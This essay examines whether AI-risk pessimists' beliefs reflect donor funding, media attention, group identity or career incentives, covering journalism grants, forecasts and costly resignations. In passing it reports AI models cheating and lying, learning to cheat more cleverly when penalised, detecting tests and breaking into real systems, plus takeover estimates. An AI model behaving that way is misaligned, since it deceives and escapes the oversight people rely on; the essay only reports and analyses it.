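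Other groups are doing the same. The Future of Life Institute started a digital media programme in 2025 and has funded 30 projects. According to its application form, it plans to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship supports experienced creators for eight weeks, during which 60% of their posts must be about AI's impact on society. A fellow could meet that requirement with videos about automation at work and never mention extinction. One fellow, Janet Oganah, posts mainly about AI and jobs. The requirement restricts the fellows' subject more than their conclusions, although the people who teach them about the subject have firm conclusions of their own.

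The movement's interest in the public is fairly new. For about ten years before that, donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars persuading elite institutions to take existential risk seriously, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. If the movement had depended on public alarm for funding, it would probably have turned to the public sooner.

### Grants to journalists

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism places early-career journalists in major newsrooms for 12-month fellowships covering AI, and it pays their salaries. It had seven fellows in 2024 and 16 in 2025, at outlets such as Bloomberg, the Guardian and NBC News. Tarbell's largest donor is Coefficient Giving, and the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund have each given between $100,000 and $1 million.

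The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism also gives grants for individual stories. An early call for applications offered $1,000 to $15,000 for reporting on subjects that included "current & future harms from frontier models". By June 2026 the maximum was $20,000, and *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting* (Roush, 2026) listed six subjects: AI companies' accountability, policy and politics, explainers, governments and militaries, jobs, and China. Alignment and extinction are not on the list, though a reporter could cover them under several of those subjects.

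Critics see the programme as donors buying coverage. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reviewed what the 2025 fellows had published and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects. This finding is weak without a comparison, because unsubsidised AI reporters also write about safety and regulation. The fellows also covered cheating, deepfakes and the energy use of data centres, which have little to do with the donors' main worry. A few of their stories were positive.

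Tarbell has several safeguards for editorial independence. Its executive director, Cillian Crosson, told the Washington Examiner that fellows and their newsrooms "maintain complete autonomy from Tarbell". An independent panel of experienced journalists judges grant applications. According to Creative Writing News, the panel includes Casey Newton, founder of the technology newsletter Platformer. Tarbell's staff do not see a story before publication, and the published article names Tarbell as a funder.

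When a Tarbell fellow at NBC News wrote about accusations that OpenAI was using legal tactics to silence opponents, NBC disclosed that one of those opponents, the Future of Life Institute, helps to fund Tarbell. Readers could then discount the story if they wished, but they had no way to tell whether a reporter with different funding would have chosen it.

*$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a hostile article in the newsletter The Dossier, mainly argues that whoever decides which proposals get thousands of dollars has editorial power before anyone writes a word. The title refers to the average grant per article, which it takes from Tarbell's public figures. The argument is sound, although the article is partisan and treats nearly all worry about AI as an attempt to fear and contain the technology. When the judges disagree, Tarbell's staff decide which proposals to fund, and rules against interfering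 with a reporter's copy don't limit that power.

The power could be considerable because the field is small. In the same early call, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism estimated that there were only a few dozen full-time AI reporters. Sixteen fellows are a large addition to a group that size, even if each writes what they would have written anyway.

There is also some evidence that the safeguards work. Tarbell publishes Transformer, which criticised Public First Action for hiding its donors. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* names Coefficient Giving as its main funder and promises editorial independence from it. A funder paying for propaganda would not have wanted an article that embarrassed the largest political group campaigning for AI safety.

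### A bestseller that cost more than it earned

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title shortens their thesis that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. They wrote that they did not mean this as hyperbole.

The book makes one of the most alarming claims about AI, and it has had more attention than most books on the subject. It reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list, and the New Yorker included it among the best books of the year so far. Its endorsers included former US Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, actress Whoopi Goldberg, and Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon. Some reviewers called it a must-read, while others dismissed it. MIRI says the authors' interviews and other appearances had millions of views.

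The book did not make money for MIRI, however. In its appeal to donors that winter, MIRI wrote that the costs of producing and promoting the book had "far exceeded any income", and the authors had said before publication that they would probably never "see a dime" from it. MIRI published no accounts for the book, so outsiders cannot verify this. But the publicity may have brought in some of the new donors that December, and it may have encouraged Moskovitz to make his much larger gift a few weeks later.

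MIRI could not count on that, and it told supporters that it was too early to judge the book's impact. A sincere organisation would accept a loss on a bestseller to spread its view, but so would one that wanted prominence and could afford the loss. MIRI could afford it because of the donations it had received by 2021.

### Where alarm stops paying

The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, doubts that messages like the book's title can mobilise the public. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, each of which showed four randomly chosen messages and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Messages about jobs did best, those about children were also very effective, and those about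 extinction came last. Even among 18- to 24-year-olds, the age group that liked the extinction messages most, the theme came fourth out of six.

The Philadelphia Inquirer summarised Seismic's research as finding that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI. But the experiment measured what would move people to sign a petition or contact a politician, and people can worry about something without acting on it. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which about 60% of people were concerned about losing control of AI. That is no lower than the figures in Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), a survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries, where 60% worried about AI replacing human relationships and 57% about mass unemployment. The experiment also forced people to choose between messages, so the one in last place might still have some effect.

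Online search data support the finding about action. After the extinction statement and the pause letter of 2023, searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations: people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage most with dangers they can connect to their own lives. The last fits the results for jobs and children, but it doesn't explain everything people fear. Travis M.'s *What's scaring people about AI?*, a separate study of 16 worries, found that 55% were highly concerned about AI's effects on society and only 2.4% worried more about themselves than about society. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest, and most of the other worries were close together,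 so a ranking of fears depends a good deal on which ones are listed.

Seismic did its research before Coxon's resignation and the attack on Hugging Face, and messages about extinction might do better in a test today. But in 2025, a group that wanted the largest possible public response would have talked about jobs and children, as Seismic recommends. MIRI put everyone's death in the title of its book. If Seismic is right, that was a poor choice for mobilising the public, and it is hard to explain by a wish to please the audience. It may still have been a good choice for selling books, since a title has to interest only the small minority who might buy one.

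Alarm can also bring blame, which can hurt critics whether or not it is fair. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers" after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that someone using the alleged attacker's name on Substack had written about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That doesn't show that the book caused the attack, and Lehane works for a company that the book's authors want to stop.

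Whoever makes the most frightening video gets the views, but the blame falls on pessimists in general, including those who choose their words carefully. A creator therefore has less reason to hold back than the movement as a whole. Politicians may also stop listening to the details. Merve Hickok, who runs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a nonprofit concerned with fairness and accountability, said that money on both sides had polarised the field, so that policymakers either embrace AI safety or push back against it.

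### New beliefs or a different choice of speakers

The evidence so far is about what people publish and what audiences reward, but attention could also change what pessimists believe. If it did, we would expect their views to harden after they became well known. Yudkowsky doesn't fit that pattern, because he called the situation "incredibly grim" more than a year before his article in Time and long before his bestseller.

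Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic in 2022 and later started Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies how AI can evade human control. After a couple of years, he decided that there was plenty of such research and that the field needed people to explain it. He found that strangers in bars and airports understood nothing if he mentioned "mesa-optimizers" (AI systems that develop goals of their own during training), but wanted to hear more when he said, "I think we might all die". He presents this as a new way of saying what he already thought. Someone who gets that reaction every time might find the claim harder to doubt after a few years, but nothing in his story suggests that the reaction has made him more pessimistic.

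Hank Green, who makes SciShow, offers slight evidence against the idea that money and views change people's beliefs. After the sponsored episode and an interview with a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he said he still leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone. Motivated reasoning is more likely in Spartz's case because his audience comes to him for stories of disaster, but nobody has measured whether his beliefs followed his view counts.

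There is better evidence that attention affects which researchers the public hears. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a paper on how social psychology came to present such a bleak picture of human nature, summarises decades of research on editors. They favour events that are negative, large and unexpected, and the end of humanity would be all of these. Researchers' own worries are more varied. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which only 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry, and it did not make the top ten. (A researcher could put misinformation first and still think alignment is off track, so the true number of pessimists may be much higher than 3%.)

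The sharing figures give a rough idea of how strong this selection could be. Suppose 100 researchers each write one article about alignment, and 30 of them think it is off track. If readers share the gloomy articles 1.91 times as often as the others, those 30 articles will make up 45% of the links people see. If editors are also twice as likely to publish a gloomy article, the share rises to 62%. Readers would then believe that most researchers think alignment is off track, even though every author is honest and 70 of the 100 disagree.

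A negative word in the headline, by contrast, would raise the pessimists' share of clicks only from 30% to about 30.5%. These numbers are illustrative, and the 1.91 comes from general news, not articles about AI. But they suggest that a pessimist gains little from making her headlines more negative, while editors and readers who prefer bad news can greatly change the overall picture without her help. A reader can correct for this by ignoring how many gloomy articles she has seen and finding out how many researchers hold that view. She has no reason to trust each pessimist less.

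## Identity, careers and changing one's mind

A researcher who earns little and never appears on television can still have personal reasons to keep believing that alignment is off track. Suppose Anna has held that view for ten years. She met her partner at a workshop on AI risk, most of her friends work in the field, and she gave up another career because she thought the problem was urgent. If a new experiment suggests that alignment is going well and she accepts the result, she could lose some of those friends, and the ten years could look wasted. She therefore has a reason to search for a flaw in the experiment, and may not notice that she is searching harder than usual.

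### Group loyalty and a table of numbers

Psychologists call this identity-protective reasoning, motivated reasoning by someone who wants to keep their place in a group. Kahan, Dawson and colleagues explain in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* why it can make sense for an individual. One citizen's opinion about climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but if it differs from his group's, he can lose his friends' trust and even work.

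A 2013 experiment tested this on 1,111 American adults, using tables of invented results that were easy to misread. In one version, 223 people who used a new skin cream got better and 75 got worse, while 107 people who didn't use it got better and 21 got worse. The 223 makes the cream look effective, but only 75% of its users improved, compared with 84% of the people who didn't use it. Other participants saw the same kind of table presented as crime figures from cities that had or hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns.

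People who were good with numbers did much better on the skin cream question. Answers to the handgun question split along political lines, most widely among the most numerate. Many readers concluded that clever people are better at fooling themselves, which would be a problem for a community that prides itself on clear thinking.

That part of the result has not held up well. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, list one independent team that replicated it, six papers that failed to replicate it and three with mixed results. Kahan and a co-author had blamed such failures on small, unrepresentative samples, so Stagnaro and colleagues recruited 2,355 people from a panel that one of the original researchers accepted as representative, and tested five political topics. Numerate people did better whether or not the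 right answer suited their politics.

Identity still mattered. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their side, and the gap fell only to 8.1 points after accounting for what they already believed about the topic. Being good with numbers neither reduced nor increased this bias.

If loyalty affected Anna as much as it affected these participants, it would matter fairly little. If the 9.3 points were split evenly between the two cases, she would say "off track" about 95% of the time when it was true, instead of 90%, and about 35% of the time when it was false, instead of 30%. A listener who thought there was a 50% chance that alignment was off track would raise that to 73% after hearing her say so, instead of 75%. But loyalty may affect Anna more, because the participants spent only about 11 minutes on an online survey that their friends would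 never see, while she has spent ten years on her question and her friends will ask what she thinks of the new experiment.

### A small world

Many of the people Anna would have to disappoint are effective altruists or rationalists, two groups that overlap. The rationalist subculture grew up around Yudkowsky's essays on LessWrong. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that most safety researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area have close friends, colleagues or lovers in their own office or at a leading AI company. Alex Altair, who had recently been recruiting for a small research team, said it was "just so much easier" to hire someone he already knew.

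In 2023, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson called AI safety a "near-monoculture". Campos and Schiff think rationalist culture is partly responsible for that criticism. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* suggests how such a culture sustains itself. The paper argues that the community's recruiting and research reinforce each other through channels such as web forums and career advice. A newcomer may therefore learn the arguments, find a job and have her work judged within the same community.

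This makes agreement between its members less informative. In November 2026, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* opened with alarming quotations from Kokotajlo, Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR. Christiano and Cotra are married. Each may have reached their view independently, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two strangers would be.

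In 2021, Eli Lifland, who forecasts AI progress with Kokotajlo, expected AGI around 2060, partly because he assumed that people in AI safety were biased towards early dates or had joined the field because they already expected AGI soon. In January 2024 he expected it in 2038, and by the middle of that year in 2035. In AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, he writes that he has forgotten exactly why he changed his mind, but thinks it was partly from "spending a bunch of time around people with shorter timelines". He may have been persuaded by their arguments or simply absorbed their mood, and he probably can't tell which.

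Defenders of the community could cite the same confession, since few professions encourage people to publish such things about themselves. Campos and Schiff list openness to inconvenient truths among rationalist values. AI Futures Project also admits in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that the forecasters may have been "subconsciously biased" towards their existing views when choosing numbers for their model, although they tried not to look at the results as they did so. A person in this culture can gain respect by admitting a mistake, but it is easier to admit being wrong about a date than to tell everyone that the danger they have organised their lives around is small.

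Some researchers also dispute the charge. In a discussion called *Intellectual diversity in AI safety*, one said they had entered the field before reading *Superintelligence*, the 2014 Nick Bostrom book that brought many others in, and despite disliking MIRI's approach. That is only one person's history, but while nearly everyone in the field thinks advanced AI could be catastrophic, they differ widely on whether researchers can make it safe in time. Anna would risk a lot by saying that AI isn't dangerous, but much less by saying that alignment research is going fairly well, because many people in her social circle already say that.

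### What a safety career needs

Anna's job gives her a different reason to care about the answer. Like the fundraiser for alignment research, she does best when the problem is open, because her expertise would lose much of its value if alignment were solved or hopeless.

AI companies also give researchers a strong incentive to be optimistic about alignment. According to Transformer, the average computer science doctoral student receives about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. The companies also have the most advanced models, and many researchers feel they must work there to study them. Researchers who think a company can build advanced AI safely can accept a job there with a clear conscience, but those who think nobody can must turn it down, find a reason why working there would help, or change their minds.

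Campos and Schiff describe a group that hopes to automate safety research with language models, and say its members are more enthusiastic about the companies' safety strategies. Others expect this to fail and want a pause. The first group will supply more of the companies' staff, so part of the optimism inside the companies is a selection effect. Pay and daily contact with colleagues may strengthen that optimism.

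Company staff also have less freedom to publish bad news. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that there was "a much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. Another former employee said that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, so people avoided projects they might not be allowed to publish. Both spoke anonymously, and only about OpenAI. A researcher who says the safety work is failing also contradicts her employer's claim to be the right company to build AI safely.

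Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, yet in three public lectures in November 2026 he argued that none of the available ways to stop models cheating and lying could yet be relied on, and that companies should probably slow down. In Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. His board seat gives him a reason to be gentler about OpenAI. But his main job is running the Alignment Research Center, which is working on a theoretical backup in case today's methods fail, and his warning makes that work look more valuable. He could look brave or self-serving if only one of these positions were mentioned.

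### Kokotajlo's forecasts

If identity and career kept pessimists' beliefs in place, pessimists would rarely change their minds, especially toward less alarming views. Kokotajlo has the best public record for checking this. He leads the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, AI takes over AI research in 2027 and superintelligence soon follows. The project has since collected his estimates of the date by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving, defining AGI as an AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

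| When he gave the estimate | 50% chance of AGI by | What he said or what had changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | Inferred from another forecast |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | Inferred from another forecast |
| November 2020 | 2030 | Spoke of a "point of no return" |
| December 2022 | 2027 | Had joined OpenAI |
| February 2025 | 2028 | Colleagues' analysis of what AI tests leave out, and slower gains from pretraining (the first stage of training) |
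| August 2025 | End of 2029 | A conversation with another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt |
| November 2025 | 2030 | Progress slower than in *AI 2027* |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | A new forecasting model |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | Faster progress in coding |

Kokotajlo's move to later dates in 2025 was awkward for him because he was best known for a scenario called *AI 2027*. Some newspapers treated the change as a postponed apocalypse. The Irish Examiner, under the headline "AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", reported that the new forecast put superintelligence in 2034. AI Futures Project replied that such coverage had compared the year the project once thought most likely with the output of a new model that used Lifland's assumptions instead of Kokotajlo's. Someone who cared mainly about attention would have done better to keep the 2027 date until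 that year arrived.

In April 2026 he moved the other way, bringing forward his date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that METR's measurements now suggested that the length of task AI could complete was doubling every four months, where he had previously assumed five and a half, and that Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In August, he moved his dates slightly earlier again.

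However, Kokotajlo's dates changed when other people's did. Wiblin (2026) says short forecasts spread through the AI world in early 2025, after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, and that opinion shifted back later that year. He asks whether research results or just mood caused the changes. Forecasts shortened again after 5 November 2026, when METR reported that AI development at Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Kokotajlo wrote that the intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, seemed to be coming in 2027 "after all".

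Few of the people who changed their forecasts could check METR's evidence, because Anthropic had redacted the most important part. thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the changes but complained that people should have made many of them months earlier, when the AI companies were already saying similar things about their own progress. A good forecaster shouldn't be able to predict the direction of her next revision, because if she could, she should make it now. If thezvi is right, some people were waiting for a source their community trusted. Waiting may be sensible when the alternative is a company's own claims, but it makes their revisions less independent than they look.

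Kokotajlo's willingness to revise his AGI dates is also little evidence that he would revise his risk estimate as readily in response to good news on alignment. In June 2024, he told the New York Times that there was a 70% chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity. In the autumn of 2026, the Turkish newspaper Sözcü reported the same figure, for catastrophes such as human extinction, in *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı* ("He risked everything to give a warning"). Between the two reports, he had moved his AGI date more than three years later and then partly reversed the change. Extra years should help alignment research at least a little. His risk estimate may have changed and changed back, or he may think a few years make no difference.

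Some people outside the community have reached similar conclusions. Ege Erdil, who co-founded a company that aims to automate work, has a business reason to dislike calls for a halt. In a conversation published that November, he put the chance of an intelligence explosion producing AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Patel (2026), who hosted them for *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, found that they agreed on much more than he had expected. They still disagreed about, among other things, how reassuring it is that current AIs mostly seem nice, which bears much more directly on alignment than any forecast date does.

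### People who rejected MIRI's arguments

Alex Turner had reason to be attached to the pessimists' case. He had proved that, in a wide range of situations, the best way to pursue most goals involves gaining power, and many pessimists cited his theorems. But in July 2022, he argued in "Reward Is Not the Optimization Target" that training an AI with rewards does not usually make reward its goal. A reward strengthens whatever processes in the network led to it, and those could produce many different motives. He has also warned against treating his theorems, which concern perfectly optimal agents, as evidence about the networks people actually train.

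In March 2023, Quintin Pope published a long list of objections to Yudkowsky's claim that everyone is going to die. Yudkowsky often compares training an AI to evolution, which selected humans for having children and produced people who use contraception. Pope argued that the comparison fails because evolution acted on genes and left most learning to each person's lifetime, whereas developers directly adjust what a network has learned. That November, he and Nora Belrose, who led interpretability research at the nonprofit EleutherAI, argued that AI is "easy to control" because developers can inspect and alter every part of a network, which nobody can do with a human brain. They put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1%.

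None of the three seems to have lost a career over this. Turner went to work at Google DeepMind. Pope's argument about evolution won $50,000, one of two first prizes in Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest for essays that might change its thinking about AI risk. That doesn't fit well with the idea that donors pay only for alarm. But Open Philanthropy already thought MIRI too pessimistic, so an essay against one of MIRI's main arguments was not very unwelcome. People who publish their disagreement are also easier to count than people who quietly leave because their friends have stopped inviting them.

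### People who became more worried

Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another founder of modern AI, were instead attached to optimism, because pessimism cast doubt on their life's work. When Hinton left Google in May 2023, he said he no longer thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. He had also come to think that digital minds had an advantage over brains, because many copies of a model can share what each one learns. Bengio told a US Senate committee that July that researchers had once expected human-level AI to take decades or even centuries, but it might now take only years or a couple of decades.

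Bengio has since said that he encountered arguments about AI's dangers years earlier but ignored them because he wanted to feel good about his work. This identity-protective reasoning kept him, an AI developer, optimistic. Pessimists can cite him when they accuse AI developers of wishful thinking, but they have no reason to assume that they are immune to similar reasoning.

Both men mainly changed their minds about how soon AI would become powerful, which supports the claim that alignment is off track only because it leaves less time for alignment research. They could also change their minds without much risk to their careers, since they had already won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Their warnings then brought them a new kind of influence.

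Bengio has changed his mind again. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build an AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. The following January he told Fortune that this research had made him much more optimistic. He gave a technical reason, but the change also suits his new position, since the founder of an alignment nonprofit benefits from believing that the problem is unsolved and that his own approach is promising. Still, his optimism grew after he started raising funds, which anyone who attributes his alarm to money would have to explain.

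### When a view stays the same

Yudkowsky has believed for about twenty years that superintelligence would probably kill everyone unless somebody first solved an extremely hard problem, but his picture of how it would arrive has changed. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined a fairly small program that rewrote its own code and improved very quickly. Then DeepMind's Go-playing systems, which were trained neural networks, improved faster than he expected without rewriting themselves. In October 2017, he wrote that he had lost money betting against such rapid progress. He concluded that reality was even further from Hanson's view than his own had been, and he ended up at least as worried as before.

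That looks suspicious, but a surprise can support the conclusion a person already holds. How far somebody should move also depends on how sure they already were. Suppose Carl is 99% sure that alignment is off track and Anna is only 50% sure. Both see an encouraging result that is three times as likely if alignment is on track. Anna should fall to 25%, but Carl should fall only to 97%, a change nobody else would notice. After three more independent results that were just as encouraging, however, Carl should be down to 55%. If he still said 99%, he would have to explain why those results didn't count.

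A person may also keep the same view because the evidence continues to support it. thezvi (2026) remarks in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that, apart from the timing, the world Christiano now describes is very close to the one he might have described in 2016. Christiano supports his view with recent cases of models that learned to cheat more cleverly when developers penalised cheating. A critic could reply that Christiano noticed these cases because he was expecting them. To settle that, someone would have to look at the research itself, including the results that went well.

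Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Erdil's company, tried this with Yudkowsky in October 2023. He argued that MIRI's older writings had treated getting a machine to understand human values as a large part of the problem. Since GPT-4 could judge everyday moral situations about as sensibly as most people, he thought MIRI should have become more optimistic. Yudkowsky and his colleagues answered that they had always expected a sufficiently intelligent AI to understand what people value, and that the hard part was making it care. If Barnett read the old essays correctly, Yudkowsky dropped part of his argument without becoming any less worried, but if MIRI's reading is the right one, GPT-4's moral judgement was not the good news Barnett thought it was.

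## What pessimists have given up, and what it shows

A few pessimists have made sacrifices for their view, such as giving up a fortune or going without food, or have come close. Their defenders cite this as proof that the accusers are wrong about motives. Such sacrifices are harder to fake than arguments. Debates over old essays can't settle whether a pessimist believes what she says, because anyone can keep arguing for a view that suits them.

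### When a sacrifice is evidence

The economist Michael Spence explained in "Job Market Signaling" (1973) how an act can reveal something that nobody can observe directly. In his main example, employers can't tell able applicants from less able ones. An able worker is worth 2 to an employer and a less able one is worth 1. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least *y* years of education and 1 to everyone else. A year of education costs a less able worker 1, but it costs an able worker only 0.5 because she finds studying easier. Education then separates the two groups if both of these conditions hold:

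- 2 − *y* < 1, so that a less able worker is better off without the education
- 2 − *y*/2 > 1, so that an able worker is better off with it

Both are true when *y* is between 1 and 2. If employers asked for less than one year, everyone would study, and if they asked for more than two, nobody would. In between, employers can tell from a diploma who is able, even if the courses taught nothing. Economists call earning such a diploma a costly signal.

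For someone who warns about AI, the condition is:

gain from the act < expected cost of the act < gain from the act + value of speaking freely to a believer

The gain is whatever a pretender and a believer would both get, such as an audience or a new job. If they would have to give up more than that gain is worth, pretenders won't do it, but believers will as long as being able to warn people is worth the sacrifice to them.

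Suppose a researcher is leaving an AI company with shares worth $1.7 million, and the company threatens to take them unless she promises never to criticise it. She thinks there is a 90% chance that it would carry out the threat, so refusing has an expected cost of $1.53 million. Refusing would also bring her fame and a new career, together worth $500,000. If she were only pretending to be worried about AI, she would sign, because refusing would leave her about $1 million worse off. If she believed her own warnings and valued speaking freely at $1.5 million, she would come out $470,000 ahead by refusing.

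The signal fails if she thinks the company is bluffing. If she sees only a 20% chance of losing the shares, her expected cost is $340,000, and even a pretender would refuse for the sake of the $500,000. It also fails if fame is worth $2 million to her. So a listener needs to know what she expected to lose and gain when she decided, which may be very different from what happened later.

### Kokotajlo's shares

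Kokotajlo faced roughly this choice when he resigned from OpenAI in April 2024. The company's standard exit papers included a promise not to disparage the company, and people who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. He refused and was prepared to lose all of his shares, which were worth about $1.7 million according to a New York Times report carried by the NZ Herald. TIME later put the figure at about $2 million. Kokotajlo estimated that the shares would have made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

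As far as outsiders can tell, he kept his shares. Vox made the terms public that May. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that on 23 May OpenAI told former employees it had not cancelled any vested shares and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company was "incredibly sorry" for changing the language only then, according to NBC Los Angeles. Vox had also seen papers in which OpenAI threatened to bar another departing employee from future share sales if he didn't sign, and shares in a private company are worth much less to someone who can't sell them.

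Kokotajlo risked most of his family's wealth but seems not to have lost it. That hardly weakens the evidence that he was sincere, since he made his decision about a month before OpenAI backed down. If, as OpenAI says, it had never taken anyone's shares, the risk may have been small. But OpenAI had threatened in its paperwork to take his, and he had no way to know the risk was small.

Someone only pretending to be pessimistic would also have needed to expect a large reward. Kokotajlo did become famous, TIME profiled him, and a year later his new organisation published *AI 2027*. But soon after resigning he wrote that he wasn't sure what he wanted to say about OpenAI and was a bit scared of media attention. Refusing had some career value, because a few people in AI safety thought that anyone who had signed such a promise to an AI company should not lead an organisation in the field. It is hard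 to believe that an unknown governance researcher would have valued that career benefit at $1.5 million.

One supporter offered to try to raise money to repay a substantial part of what he had given up. The offer was generous, but if people in the field regularly repaid such losses, refusing to sign would cost little and would show much less about the next person who refused.

His beliefs also reduced how much he stood to lose. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 70%, as he did, and expects to enjoy savings only if it doesn't happen should value $1.7 million at about $510,000. Giving up the money still signals sincerity, because believers lose less by it than pretenders do, just as studying is easier for Spence's able workers. But a newspaper reader who imagines losing $1.7 million will probably overestimate how much it hurts a sincere pessimist.

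Kokotajlo's refusal doesn't by itself show that he was pessimistic about alignment research outside OpenAI. In an email to his team, he wrote that he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly". Someone who thought alignment research was going well everywhere else could have written the same and made the same sacrifice. His forecasts and his 70% estimate do show that his pessimism went further.

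### Two resignations

Hinton gave up much less when he left Google. He was 75 and had worked there part-time for a decade, according to WHDH, having joined when Google bought his company for $44 million in 2013 (Fortune, 2023). Many people with far less money would have retired by that age. He also gained a lot of attention, and said that requests to talk came every two minutes after he announced his resignation (Fortune, 2023). By Spence's conditions, his resignation is a weak signal, because even someone with mild doubts about AI might have resigned on those terms.

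Hinton said he left Google so that he could talk about AI's dangers "without considering how this impacts Google", as quoted in DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023). Leaving removed a conflict of interest of the kind Bero and Grundy describe. He also praised Google for acting responsibly. An attention seeker probably wouldn't have done that, because attacking his old employer would have made a better story. Hinton also said he regretted his life's work, which hurt his pride a little, even if it didn't lose him much money.

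On 8 September 2026, Coxon announced that he had left Anthropic after four months. Employees there have to stay for six months before any of their shares vest (become theirs to keep), so he left with none, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*. Replying to people who think warnings from AI companies are marketing, Coxon told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

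If he had wanted money and an audience, he could have waited two months and had both. The audience might have been smaller by then, because in the week he resigned Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real systems for the fourth time. But someone only pretending to be worried would surely have minded that less than losing the shares.

The signal is weaker than this suggests because the value of the shares isn't public and Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI, where he worked before. According to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*, he also said the money barely affected his decision, and a loss that someone hardly feels is poor evidence of what he believes. On the other hand, his OpenAI shares give him a reason to keep quiet, yet he accused both companies of gambling with people's lives and suggested that a pause in improving AI models might be necessary. A pause would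 presumably make those shares less valuable.

He gained an enormous amount of attention. His post had more than 115 million views by the next day, and Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up* later put the figure at over 125 million. Wired, Axios and CBS News interviewed him. But nobody could have counted on that much attention, and most resignation posts get almost none.

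Leaving an AI company early isn't always a protest. Andrew Ho left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months to start a company, according to Fortune (2026), and he publicly worried that the leading companies' revenue would never catch up with their spending. His criticism was not about alignment, and he had a business to promote.

Coxon's sacrifice does not make up for his limited experience with alignment. He had spent three years on pretraining and moved to safety research only a week before he resigned. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared the pressure to race would make it cut corners later. He is therefore a good source on what people inside the companies say to each other and on how often models detect tests, which he called a daily fact of the work, but he knows less about whether alignment research is failing.

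Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, knows much more than Coxon. He replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10% unless governments regulated AI more strictly or companies slowed down together. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk at 70%. Neither man resigned or gave up shares. But Hubinger spoke against his own interest, about his own team's subject, while he still worked at Anthropic, and his reply is better evidence about alignment than Coxon's lost shares.

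### Hunger strikes

In September 2025 an activist, Guido Reichstadter, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. The San Francisco Standard (2025) reported that he called on the company's managers, directors and employees to stop their "reckless actions" immediately and work to repair the harm they had already caused. Days later Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, began a second strike outside Google DeepMind in London. In a statement posted in *Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind* (Remmelt, 2025), he said he was there to support Reichstadter and because "we are in an emergency".

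Outsiders can judge a hunger strike more easily than a resignation, because they don't have to work out what a block of unvested shares was worth. The hardship grows every day, and nobody can make up for it afterwards. Reichstadter displayed the number of days on a blackboard. Someone who was only pretending to be worried could manage a day or two for the cameras, but would have little reason to continue once reporters had their pictures.

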